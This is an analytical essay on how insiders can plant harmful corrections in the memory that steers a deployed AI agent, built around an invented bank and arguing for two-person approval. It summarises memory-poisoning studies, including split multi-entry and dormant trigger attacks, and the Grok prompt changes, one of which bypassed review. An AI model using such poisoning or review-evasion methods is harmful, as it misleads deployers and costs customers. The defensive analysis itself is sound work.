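# Insider manipulation of the correction memory that steers a deployed agent

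## Correction memories and the people who can write to them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, looks up what it needs, and takes actions such as issuing a refund or changing an account. Most companies deploy agents with a fixed model, so conversations do not change it. To keep such an agent from repeating the same mistake, many companies give it a correction memory, a lasting store of corrections that the agent consults in later cases while its model stays unchanged. Each correction is a statement, written or approved by a person, of what the agent got wrong and what it should do in such cases.

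A reviewer is a person whose role allows them to write, approve, edit or delete corrections. One sentence from a reviewer can change how the agent treats every later customer with a similar-looking case. Reviewers are insiders, meaning people who act through access the organisation gave them, whether or not their aims are honest. A correction is harmful if it makes the agent act against the interests it should serve, whatever its author intended. A tired reviewer who misremembers a policy can write a harmful correction as easily as a fraudster can. Memory poisoning is the deliberate placing of false or harmful content in an agent's memory, and outsiders can do it too.

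In an invented example, a bank runs an agent that handles card disputes, in which cardholders ask for money back on a purchase. The agent's correction memory holds 2,000 corrections, and staff add 400 a month. A typical correction affects about 50 disputes a day, or about 1,500 if it stays in force for thirty days. If nobody deleted or merged any corrections, the memory would double in five months.

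### Why corrections sit outside the model

The bank could retrain its model instead. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), retraining requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety testing for every update, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it acquires new ones. A bank that wants its agent to stop misreading one deadline this week won't do all that. An entry in an outside store can work in the next case, and staff can read it and delete it.

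*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a design that helps explain why an unchanged model can still behave differently. In a situation *s*, the agent retrieves a stored case *c* from its memory *M* with some probability μ, and the model then chooses an action *a* with some probability *p*, given the situation and the retrieved case. Adding up over all the stored cases gives the agent's overall behaviour:

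P(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Anyone who can write to *M* can change the left-hand side, even though the model's *p* stays fixed. So if a bank tested its agent before launch, the results apply to the agent with the memory it had then, and are a less accurate guide to its behavior 400 corrections later.

A few edits can greatly change how a system behaves. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a quality engineer corrects a deployed defect detector by reviewing misclassified images and making one yes-or-no decision per image. Each decision directly edits the detector's memory. For toothbrushes, about 13 decisions raised the detector's score on images outside the session from 0.826 to 0.972, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For safety, the version recommended for deployment restricts which edits go through, and it reaches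 only 0.927.

Correction memories predate today's agents. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) started with a fixed model that wrote scripts, or ordered steps for everyday goals. Its script for seeing an alligator allowed "drive to the zoo" and "get in the car" in either order. A user could object that people get into a car before they drive it. A second, trained model turned that remark into an edit, and a growing memory stored the remark for use on similar scripts. Accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points when the remark addressed the script at hand, and by up to 7 when the system reused a remark from an earlier case.

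*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) dropped the second model and added the stored remark to the text that GPT-3, a language model, received with the next similar question. Once a user had explained that "similar to" meant a synonym, GPT-3 received that explanation with later questions of that kind, even when a different user asked them. In tests with simulated users supplying the remarks, GPT-3 understood the intent of 98% of word-relation questions, up from 37%. Madaan and colleagues expected such a memory to serve as a buffer between retrainings, a week to several months apart.

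Tandon and colleagues warned that adversarial or incorrect feedback could pollute the memory. Madaan and colleagues assumed that no user would give adversarial feedback, but added that this assumption was unlikely to hold in real use.

### The life of a correction

Suppose a customer of the invented bank orders a sofa in January for delivery in mid-April, and it never comes. In June she asks for her money back, and the agent refuses because the purchase is more than 120 days old. She complains, and a supervisor sees that the agent counted from the wrong date.

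Errors usually come to light that way, but some systems can also detect them without a report. *MindMemOS* (2026) separates explicit feedback, which a user addresses to the memory system, from implicit feedback, which the software infers from a user's remarks to the agent during the work. It also keeps corrections that matter only to the current task out of lasting storage. The bank needs to do the same, because "Give this customer another week" is a favour to one person and shouldn't become a rule for everybody.

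The supervisor, who is a reviewer, now writes the correction: when goods never arrived, count the time limit from the promised delivery date. The condition matters as much as the instruction. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives an example from database queries. An agent asked for people aged at least 18 writes "age > 18", which leaves out eighteen-year-olds. The method tries "age >= 18", confirms that the result improves, and saves the change together with the requirement that calls for it, so that a later query for ages strictly above 18 keeps the strict comparison. The bank can't rerun a dispute to check a correction in this way, so it relies on the supervisor's judgement that "never arrived" is the right condition.

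The entry is then stored, which requires at least its text and a search key. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, argues that an entry also needs a record of its authority (what permits it to influence an action), its scope (which users, tasks, tools and period it applies to) and its provenance (who or what it came from, when, and which other entries it draws on). The survey also proposes a validation step between writing an entry and letting the agent use it. Only 87 of the works touch on validation, most of them implicitly, while 269 deal with retrieval.

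A week later another customer disputes a charge for tickets to a concert that never took place. The software compares the new case with the stored keys and picks the closest match if its similarity passes a threshold. The author no longer directly controls which cases the correction reaches, because that depends on the similarity measure. The supervisor wrote her rule with furniture in mind, and it may well be right for concerts, but she never considered them. Matching also sometimes fails outright. When Madaan and colleagues sampled GPT-3's misunderstandings on one set of ethical questions, they traced 18% to an irrelevant remark that the memory had returned.

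The model then receives the retrieved text along with the customer's message and the bank's policy, and decides what to do with all three. The concertgoer gets her refund if the retrieved text fits her case well.

After some months the store holds the sofa correction, one about concert tickets and one about a cancelled flight. Software may merge them into a broader rule: when a merchant fails to supply what the customer paid for, count from the date supply was due. This is a derived memory, a summary or rule that the system builds from earlier entries. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this step as a move from records of single cases to statements of what tends to hold across cases. No person wrote the broader rule. Ding and colleagues warn that summarising can drop the sources, which makes the rule hard to repair if the sofa correction turns out to be wrong.

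### Two ways of running such a memory

Vigil is an assistant on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes how Vigil follows the chats between customers and human support analysts and answers the questions it can. When it can't answer and an analyst does, the software extracts the analyst's solution and stores it as a question-and-answer pair, without needing anyone's approval. A reviewing agent later compares Vigil's answers with what analysts say, and keeps, updates or deletes the entries those answers were based on, also without needing approval.

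In June 2025 a host machine failed, and the automatic evacuation of its services also failed. Engineers told the first customer to move the service by hand to a reserved machine. Another customer reported the same incident later that day, and Vigil passed on the workaround before an analyst stepped in. In broader tests with the model that ByteDance uses in production, the learned knowledge raised the share of correct answers from 15% to 59%, as judged by another language model.

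Between March 2025 and January 2026, Vigil collected 272,325 entries, nearly 900 a day. Analysts write to the memory even when they don't intend to, because a quick reply to one customer can become the answer for the next. The system also treats Vigil's answer as correct if the conversation moves on without further discussion of the topic.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service agent that corrections reach much more slowly. When a conversation passes to a human, the support worker sees the agent's attempted answer and the evidence it had, and marks what went wrong. The marks feed review queues and replay tests, in which the team reruns old conversations with the proposed change. They never directly rewrite a rule, a prompt or a knowledge entry while the system is serving customers. The team also doesn't automatically trust human corrections.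 Before using its 506 groups of training examples, it threw out 14, some because the label came from what the paper calls "a weak human-correction path".

A same-day workaround like Vigil's would still be in that queue when the second customer called. That delay is a serious problem in a cloud outage, but a few days' wait seems acceptable for a rule about dispute deadlines, which might stay in force for years.

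### How much corrections can help

The best measurement of the benefit so far comes from a simulated bank. Tablan and colleagues tested an agent on 97 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark. The agent talked to a customer played by another language model, and succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in the right state. It was not given the bank's rules and had to search roughly 700 policy documents for them. The agent attempted each task four times under one of three conditions. In the baseline, it had the documents but no memory. In the second, it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson. In the third, it also received the verified sequence of correct actions after a failure, and turned that into a rule of the form "when this situation, then this action".

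For Mistral Large, a model that organisations can run on their own machines, the single-trial success rate was 0.064 in the baseline, 0.103 with verdicts alone and 0.170 with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, was tested only in the baseline and with corrections, and its rate rose from 0.248 to 0.397. The timing suggests that the memory caused the improvement. On the first pass, before the agent had any lesson from the task it was attempting, Sonnet 5 with corrections solved 26 tasks and the baseline solved 22. By the fourth pass, Sonnet 5 with corrections solved 48.

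The rules also helped a model that had not written them. Mistral Large reached 0.289 when it read the store that Sonnet 5 had built, well above its result with its own. A bank that replaces its model but keeps its memory therefore keeps whatever its reviewers put there, good or bad.

These gains are large, but each condition ran only once, the same tasks recurred, and the experimenters work for the company that makes the memory system. Results elsewhere look weaker. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three memory products with three models on 40 multi-session tasks. Two of the products clearly improved partial progress, but the rate of complete success stayed near zero.

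The more important limit for insider risk is that the feedback was perfectly reliable by design. The corrections came from the benchmark's answer key, not from a person, which let the experimenters set aside the question of noisy feedback. In keeping with this, the agent was told never to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified. If later experience seemed to conflict with such a rule, the agent had to write a separate note and leave the rule unchanged. The only exception let it combine two verified rules for situations that look alike, as long as it preserved both actions. Before any consequential step, it had to follow a verified rule or state why the rule didn't apply.

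This is sensible when the label comes from an answer key. In the card-dispute team, a colleague would supply the label, and the same instructions would protect that colleague's error from the cases that could expose it.

Human feedback contains some claims that nobody can readily confirm. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a checking component compares human support operators' replies with the company's knowledge base and available records. In one example, it found no support for an operator's statement about a 96-hour period for status updates. The operator may still be right, because the knowledge base may have a gap. An editor then has to ask the team responsible, so checking a correction can take more work than writing it.

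### What sets a correction apart

Corrections are easy to confuse with system prompts, policy documents and training feedback. A system prompt is the set of instructions that the model receives in every conversation. A policy document states the organisation's rules, and the agent can look it up but can't add to it. Training feedback consists of ratings or examples that developers use to change the model itself.

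| | Who usually writes it | Which cases it reaches | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers | Every conversation | When developers release a new version |
| Policy document | Legal, compliance or product staff | Cases where the agent looks it up | On publication |
| Training feedback | Raters, customers, support staff | Potentially all, through the changed model | After retraining |
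| Correction | Reviewers | Cases that resemble the original one | Often at once |

The combination in the last row makes corrections awkward to govern. They can take effect as fast as a new policy, but operational staff write them in the middle of a working day, and no one can list in advance the cases they'll affect.

In principle, policy should take precedence over a correction that conflicts with it, and Tablan and colleagues gave the policy documents precedence in their experiment. But many corrections exist because the policy is unclear or doesn't cover the case, so there is nothing for them to conflict with. The same experiment let the agent save a verified rule with a note that the documents gave no reason for it.

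### Who can change what

The author writes the correction and so chooses both its condition and its instruction. Banks would call this person the maker, who enters a change, and would expect a checker to verify it. Under dual control, no change takes effect until a second authorised person approves it. Without that rule there may be no approver, as with Vigil.

An approver can accept or reject a correction. With 400 corrections a month, the bank might settle for review sampling, which means checking only a chosen share of them. Many approvers could presumably also edit the corrections they approve. An approver who rewrites a condition and then approves it becomes its author, and no one else checks it.

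Administrators grant and remove reviewer access, set the similarity threshold, and decide which stores the agent may search. Lowering the threshold applies every existing correction to more cases without changing its text. Administrators would also probably carry out a rollback, which returns the memory, and where possible its effects, to the state before a bad correction. They can also override a control, which means using rank or administrator access to set it aside. A senior manager with no technical access can do this too, by telling an approver to hurry up.

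The memory supplier is the easiest of these parties to forget. Spark, the system in the banking experiment, filters out contributions it classes as malicious or low in value, merges duplicates, prunes old entries, reconciles conflicts, and derives new entries that no agent contributed. No person took part in any of this during the experiment. If the card-dispute bank bought a similar product, an engineer at the supplier could adjust the merging step and change the effect of hundreds of the bank's 2,000 corrections without writing a correction. Supplier staff who use access the bank gave them are also insiders, even if they aren't on the bank's list of reviewers.

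## How a harmful correction enters the memory and changes what the agent does

A reviewer can do harm by writing, editing or deleting a correction, and the memory rarely shows whether the reviewer made a mistake or acted on purpose.

### Six ways to do harm

Suppose the invented bank's policy gives cardholders 120 days to dispute any purchase, but a reviewer writes a false correction that gives them only 90 days for hotel bookings. She may have learned the 90-day limit in her last job, or she may know the right figure and want her team to refuse more claims. Either way, the memory holds the same sentence, and customers who dispute a hotel booking between day 91 and day 120 lose money the bank owes them.

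A correction that is right for one case can do harm if it is worded too broadly. The sofa correction tells the agent to count the time allowed for a dispute from the promised delivery date if the goods never arrived. Without the words "never arrived", it would also apply to a customer who received his sofa on time in April and no longer wants it. He would have until August to dispute a purchase he made in January. The supervisor might leave the words out because she is thinking of only one case, or a dishonest colleague might do so to help a friend whose claim has expired. An approver who checked the correction against the attached case would find that the two agree.

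Some corrections are right when the reviewer writes them but become wrong later. During a postal strike, the bank gives cardholders an extra month to send documents, and a reviewer stores this exception without an end date. The agent then keeps granting the extra month after the strike ends. Forgetting the date is an easy mistake, but a reviewer could also leave it out deliberately so that the extension continues.

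Other corrections weaken a safeguard. The agent normally waits for the merchant's reply before it refunds a large purchase. A reviewer who sees customers wait two weeks for replies that rarely change the result may tell the agent to skip that step for certain merchants. A reviewer colluding with people who file false claims would want the same correction. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), a study of personal assistants, finds that even ordinary conversations, with no attacker involved, can leave an assistant with risky lasting defaults.

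Deleting a good correction leaves no text to inspect. A reviewer clearing out duplicates might remove the sofa correction because it resembles the one about concert tickets, and the agent would go back to refusing refunds to customers whose goods never arrived. Another reviewer might delete it because they think those refunds cost the bank too much. The memory would look the same in both cases, and only a log of deletions would show that a correction had been removed.

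Harm is hardest to see when it comes from several small changes that add up. In March, one correction lets the agent accept a customer's description in place of a receipt for small purchases. In April, another lets it decide in the cardholder's favor if the merchant doesn't reply within five days. In May, a third raises the limit for what counts as small. Each saves time, and a reasonable person could defend each one. Together they let the agent refund a fairly large purchase with only the customer's description as evidence. The changes could come from three reviewers working independently or from one reviewer who spread them over three months.

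In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of accumulation on 1,227 hand-checked cases. They planted harmful entries in the memories of agents built on ten different models, and later asked each agent a question that should make it use those entries. The agents gave the harmful answer 52% of the time when the harm depended on several entries that each looked plausible, compared with 45% for a single openly harmful entry.

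The difference grew when software checked each new entry for consistency before storing it. The rate for single entries fell to 5%, but the rate for combined entries fell only to 23%. With such checks, 39% of the combined attacks got into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve all the pieces. When it retrieved them all, it gave the harmful answer 84% of the time. An approver at the bank who reads one correction at a time would probably have the same trouble detecting attacks split across several entries.

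### Why this is worse than one wrong answer

If the model misreads a single dispute, it harms one customer, and the next may well get the right answer. A typical correction at the bank affects about 1,500 disputes in thirty days, and a harmful one can push many of them in the same wrong direction. That consistency also makes the error harder to notice, because a wrong answer given to everyone looks like policy, whereas staff may spot similar customers getting different answers.

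The harm can also spread to other agents. In Spark, the memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested, all connected agents share one store, so a lesson from one customer's case can reach an agent that serves other people or runs on a different model. If the bank connected its telephone agent to the dispute team's store, the telephone agent would pick up the 90-day hotel rule too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes other routes, such as messages between agents and files that one agent writes and another reads. Deleting the entry from the bank's memory wouldn't remove it from those files.

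A harmful correction may have no effect for months. One that a reviewer writes in January about Christmas orders may affect nobody until December, by which time her colleagues will have added about 4,400 more corrections. Gao and colleagues included entries that stayed inactive until a particular situation arose, such as the preparation of a month-end report, and these did the most damage. Agents gave the harmful answer in 77% of such cases without defences, and in 28% when software first checked entries for consistency. A bank that tests a correction on this week's disputes won't find a problem that only affects disputes in December.

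Merging makes a harmful correction harder to find, though it doesn't always make it stronger. When a new entry restates something Spark already holds, the software merges it into the older entry as supporting evidence, so two reviewers who misremember the same deadline would make the mistake look better supported. However, Gao and colleagues found that memories which keep the original text intact were the most vulnerable. Summarising weakened the planted content somewhat, and breaking it into separate facts weakened it more. A bank can't rely on this weakening, because *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory as something that can look benign while it steers later output. A weakened mistake may still change decisions after its original wording has disappeared.

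Stored entries can also gain trust they don't deserve. Agents using Spark report whether an entry was useful, and those reports affect a trust estimate that helps determine which entries come up first. Customers are usually satisfied when they get a refund they weren't entitled to, so the bank's agent might well judge a correction that leads to such refunds useful.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in Hermes, an agent that turns completed tasks into reusable procedures. Hermes treats every step that ran without an error as validated, and builds later versions of the procedure around it. This test wouldn't catch a refund that the bank shouldn't have made, because the refund would also run without an error.

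### Three changes to Grok's instructions

The closest public cases involve Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In 2025, three changes to Grok's system instructions altered its behavior. These cases show what happens when staff change an agent's instructions, but they didn't involve correction memories, so they don't show how retrieval or merging would affect the outcome.

In February, an employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that users discovered the instruction by asking Grok to explain its reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder, said the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone at xAI to confirm it.

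*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Press reports call the episode brief but give no exact duration. In the statements they quote, Babuschkin announced no new control. He argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI left its prompts open for users to inspect. The instruction could have been a clumsy attempt to improve Grok or a deliberate attempt to protect Musk. xAI's account favours the first reading, but the prompt alone doesn't show which is right.

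The May incident was more serious because someone got around xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, that person changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, a streaming service or a photo from a dog show.

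Users noticed quickly. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI made fixes the same Wednesday, so the change was probably live for less than a day. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how the change had escaped review.

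Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day, suspected that someone had written in a fixed answer and accidentally made it appear far more often than intended. If she was right, that mistake exposed the change. A version that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. Corrections are narrow by design, so a harmful one would be harder to notice from the start.

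Grok's failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to code that feeds into the chatbot restored a set of old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI noticed bad responses that morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

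xAI ran experiments to find the instructions responsible and identified three. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. That sounds harmless, and for most posts it probably is, but it led Grok to echo extremist ones. This is much like a correction that works for the case its author had in mind and fails on others.

xAI's explanation may not be complete. Czopek notes that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and experts interviewed for the article thought that Grok's training had probably contributed as well. xAI said it had removed the old code and reworked the system, and that it would publish the new prompt. An unofficial copy of its statement on the website *groks instructies* also lists extra testing, monitoring and checks before release.

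Less than two months earlier, xAI had promised that employees wouldn't be able to change the prompt without review, but the July instructions arrived through an update to other code. The bank could face the same problem if it required approval for every correction but let its memory supplier update the merging software unchecked, or restore an old copy of the store that still held deleted entries.

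The comparison probably makes detection look too easy. System instructions reach every conversation, and Grok's replies were public, so thousands of people could see and compare the same strange answer. The bank's customers discuss their own purchases with the agent in private. At 50 disputes a day, a typical correction would affect only about 33 in 16 hours, and a customer who wrongly loses a hotel claim has no way of knowing that others lost theirs too.

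### What the poisoning experiments measured

Research papers on agent memory don't seem to report any case of a reviewer corrupting a correction memory, though news reports may. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Such memories are fairly new, and a company that found a harmful correction would have little reason to announce it. Dash and colleagues mention real incidents of memory poisoning involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but their own study is about outside attackers.

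The experiments are most useful for showing what happens after a bad entry is in memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. An attacker hides instructions in a document, and the assistant that reads it stores a false memory about its user. To measure the later effects, the researchers placed such memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the document.

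When the new task was related to the planted memory and involved taking actions, the software retrieved the memory 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Once retrieved, the memory led the agent to do what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. On unrelated tasks, the software retrieved the memory only 13% to 18% of the time, and the agent used the retrieved memory 6% to 17% of the time. A harmful correction at the bank would presumably do most of its damage in disputes that resemble its stated condition, and would occasionally affect other tasks.

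A few entries can have a large influence if they resemble common tasks. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) gave a data-analysis agent a memory of 110 records, 10 of which recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation. Over 12 ordinary queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (48%) came from the unsafe 10. If the agent had picked records at random, about four of the 48 would have been unsafe.

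The test was small, and the researchers counted what the agent retrieved, not how often it then took the shortcut. They say the contamination lasts until someone purges the memory, but they infer this from how the agent stores its records on disk and didn't track it over months. Even if a harmful correction is only one of 2,000, the bank should still be concerned, because the correction's influence depends much more on how many disputes it matches.

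A planted entry's influence also depends on how the agent reads its memory. Dash and colleagues planted entries in two agents running the same model, Hermes and OpenClaw, and then opened a new session with a related request. Of the entries that had reached memory, 65% influenced Hermes on average, but only 17% influenced OpenClaw. Hermes loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw sees an entry only if it initiates a search. The agent in the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues also had to search, although it received a reminder of when to do so. If a bank inserts matching corrections into every dispute, both good and harmful corrections will affect the agent more reliably.

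None of these percentages estimates the risk from insiders. The attackers in all four studies have no direct access to the memory and must trick the agent into storing their content. Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude people with privileged access and memories shared by several users, but the bank's correction memory involves both. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) is an exception because it includes a malicious or compromised insider among its attackers.

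The numbers from Pulipaka and colleagues show how much this assumption matters. Their attack has to succeed at three steps, so its overall chance of success is roughly a product:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, once stored) × P(used, once retrieved)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the six models. For related tasks involving actions, its rates for the three steps were about 0.055, 0.94 and 0.60, which multiply to 3%. Nearly all of that resistance comes from the first step, which a reviewer with permission to write corrections can skip. The rates for the remaining two steps multiply to 56%. Across all six models, multiplying only those two rates gives 56% to 85%, compared with the 3% to 66% that the researchers measured for the full attack.

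Those higher figures aren't estimates of insider risk either. The planted memories described one user's supposed preferences and didn't have to get past a human approver. A reviewer at the bank would normally leave their name on the entry, which might deter a fraudster but wouldn't prevent an honest mistake. The experiments also didn't measure how often reviewers write harmful corrections, which the bank would need to know to estimate its expected losses.

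*Membrane* (2026) tested an attacker who could write directly to the memory and found very little effect. In the study, a guard screens requests to an agent and consults a store of safety lessons. The attacker knew the exact format of the entries and inserted false ones, but harmful requests got past the guard at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% when the memory was clean. The false entries appeared in fewer than a tenth of the retrieved sets, and a checking component removed more than a third of those that were retrieved. The guard treated the rest as background information that it didn't have to follow.

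The bank can't assume the same result. Its supervisor writes a correction because the agent's judgement was wrong, and she needs the agent to follow that correction. If the bank let its agent treat corrections only as background information, a false 90-day limit would probably do less damage, but the sofa customer might not get her refund.

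## The case for requiring two people to approve each correction

An agent that follows its reviewers' corrections will follow harmful ones too, so it makes sense to stop a harmful correction before the agent can read it. Under dual control, the reviewer at the invented bank who believes a 90-day limit applies to hotel bookings could still write her correction, but customers could not lose money because of it unless a colleague also approved it.

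### What its defenders argue

NIST, the US standards agency, includes dual authorisation in its catalogue of security controls. Organisations that adopt it choose which commands or actions to protect, and these can't run until two authorised people approve them. NIST recommends the control against insider threats and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also asks organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response.

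Another control in the catalogue, described in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, fits a correction memory more closely because it covers changes to system-level information. It requires two people to approve each change. Both must have the skill to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it, so a colleague from the mortgage team who approves a change as a favour wouldn't meet the standard.

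Two authorised people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone, according to *CC Separation of Duties*, the Missouri Office of Administration's guideline for state agencies. A second approver may also catch an honest mistake, for example by knowing the right deadline. Requiring two approvals protects reviewers too, because a relative who wants a favour from the dispute team has to find two people willing to grant it.

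Banks have long required a second person to approve transactions, and Deccan Herald notes that their maker-checker systems require more approvers, and more senior ones, as the amount rises. By that logic, a correction deserves at least as much scrutiny as a large payment. If the average card dispute is worth $80, a correction that affects 1,500 disputes in thirty days influences decisions about $120,000, an amount few banks would let one employee send out alone.

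The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same control to companies that develop advanced AI. Security Level 5 is protection that could plausibly withstand the most capable state-backed attackers. It requires dual authorisation for critical operations, especially those involving the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. Thiergart and colleagues argue against relying on any one person, particularly because private employers can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. They want the system itself to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a key so that neither holder can use it alone.

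The draft concentrates on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A correction memory changes what an agent does without changing its weights, so a company could require two people to approve any access to the weights and still let one employee rewrite the agent's behaviour. Supporters of dual control want corrections to require two people as well. Thiergart and colleagues already address part of this risk. They count inputs that could poison a model among the assets to protect, and they keep outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening.

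### One man in two jobs at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of trades by Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore. Leeson was supposed to make low-risk profits from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, but he instead made large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds. He was head trader and also controlled the back office, which processed and recorded the trades.

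Much of the loss was in account 88888, an errors account, which trading firms use to hold small mistakes until someone can clear them. According to The Independent, staff and directors in Singapore believed that 88888 belonged to London, but no one reported it to London. Leeson had given staff standing instructions to shred the office copy of the account's statements and hand him the other copy.

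People expect odd entries in an error account, so it is a good place to hide a loss. A correction memory has the same weakness. Every entry changes what the agent would otherwise do, so a strange one doesn't look out of place.

According to the Chancellor's statement to the British Parliament on the official inquiry (Hansard, 1995), Barings' hidden loss grew from more than £20 million at the end of 1993 to more than £200 million a year later, and reached £827 million after the collapse. The bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings didn't act on the recommendation.

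Barings would probably have survived without that delay. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) dates the internal audit to August 1994 and puts the group's capital at about £350 million at the end of that year. Barings might have survived a loss of £200 million if someone had found it then. About three quarters of the eventual £827 million loss came in the following eight weeks.

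Barings had other chances to notice what Leeson was doing. London sent money to Singapore without checking the requests against any known trading position. On paper, Barings was lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and no manager accepted responsibility for his activities during 1994. The outside auditor in Singapore judged the controls satisfactory. A separate back office would have been one of several remedies.

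A clerk who merely countersigned Leeson's trades would have added little, particularly if the clerk worked for him. An independent settlement team would have compared his records with the exchange's, which he didn't control. The Barings case therefore supports dual control in which the second person has a separate source of information.

### A design for the bank's memory

Software for approving memory changes already exists. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for exchanging entries between different agents and memory products. When a write, deletion or merge needs approval, the software stores it as pending, where the agent's searches can't find it. A reviewer sees how the change differs from the current memory, then approves or rejects it, and the software records the decision and the reviewer's identity.

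The bank would need to tighten memorywire's approval procedure in three places. One reviewer's approval is enough, a change goes to review only if the request asks for it or matches a policy rule, and expiry needs no approval by default. An expiry rule can remove entries that no search has returned for a set number of days, so it could delete a correction about Christmas orders in the autumn, just before the bank needed it again. The bank should send every change to a second person, including changes to the expiry rules.

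Approval should apply to the exact text. The software can compute a short fingerprint of the instruction, its condition, the customers it covers and its end date, and attach both approvals to that fingerprint. Any later edit changes the fingerprint and cancels the approvals. Otherwise, someone could remove the words "never arrived" from the sofa correction the day after two people approved it. The rule also has to cover changes made by software. If a memory product merges three approved corrections into a broader one, nobody has approved the broader one, so it should wait for two approvals like any other change.

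Nobody should approve their own correction, so if a checker rewrites one, someone else must check the new version. The system has to enforce this per person rather than per account, because a supervisor with both a reviewer account and an administrator account could otherwise write a correction with one and approve it with the other. The software should also assign the checker, because authors will tend to pick someone agreeable or rushed.

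The checker should see how the correction changes decisions in real cases, as well as its wording. The software can run a test copy of the agent on past disputes, with and without the correction, and list the disputes where the decision changes. For the false hotel rule, the list would show customers at day 95 or day 110 losing refunds they would otherwise get. For a sofa correction that omits "never arrived", it would show a refund for a man whose sofa came on time. The rerun lets the checker consider a particular customer's case instead of judging the wording in the abstract, though it can't prove which decision is right.

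The software should choose the past disputes, because any the author chooses will resemble the case the author had in mind. It should draw them from a full year, to include Christmas, and should include disputes that only just pass the similarity threshold, where the match is most doubtful. Models can decide the same case differently on different runs, so each case needs several runs. For 400 corrections a month, with 200 disputes and three runs each way, the bank would make 480,000 runs a month. It might reasonably use fewer for a correction that matches very few disputes.

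Reruns also help detect harm that builds up over several corrections, which a checker who sees them one at a time can easily miss. The bank could run the same disputes against today's memory and the memory from three months ago. The March, April and May corrections each loosened the evidence required for refunds only slightly, but this comparison would show their combined effect.

Waiting for a second approval does limited harm, because the supervisor can refund the sofa customer today under her ordinary authority and only the general rule has to wait. At 50 disputes a day, a two-day wait means about 100 more disputes go ahead without the correction, and staff can reopen the ones that went wrong. Removing a correction that is already doing harm is more urgent, so one reviewer could be allowed to suspend it for a day while a second decides whether to remove it. This is consistent with NIST's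 caution about emergencies and stops one person from quietly deleting a good correction permanently.

The approval log needs the same protection as the correction memory. CSC-ESA reproduces a NIST control that requires two people to approve the movement or deletion of audit records. Without this control, a single administrator could remove the evidence that a correction lacked a second approval.

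### How much a second look catches

Suppose 40 of the month's 400 draft corrections contain mistakes, and each reviewer misses a bad correction with probability *m* = 0.2. With one reviewer, an average of 8 harmful corrections enter the memory. If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, both miss a bad correction with probability *m*² = 0.04, and the average falls to 1.6.

People in the same team often miss things for the same reason, such as an outdated training course or a confusing screen. Let *b* be the share of misses that have a common cause. The chance that both people miss a bad entry is then roughly

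P(both miss) = bm + ((1 − b)m)²

The first term is the share of bad entries that both people miss because of the common cause, and the second is the share that they miss for separate reasons. If *b* = 0.5, the terms are 0.10 and 0.01, so 11% of the bad entries get through.

| Who looks | Bad entries missed | Harmful corrections a month | Disputes they affect in thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 8 | 12,000 |
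| Two people, unrelated misses | 4% | 1.6 | 2,400 |
| Two people, half of misses shared | 11% | 4.4 | 6,600 |
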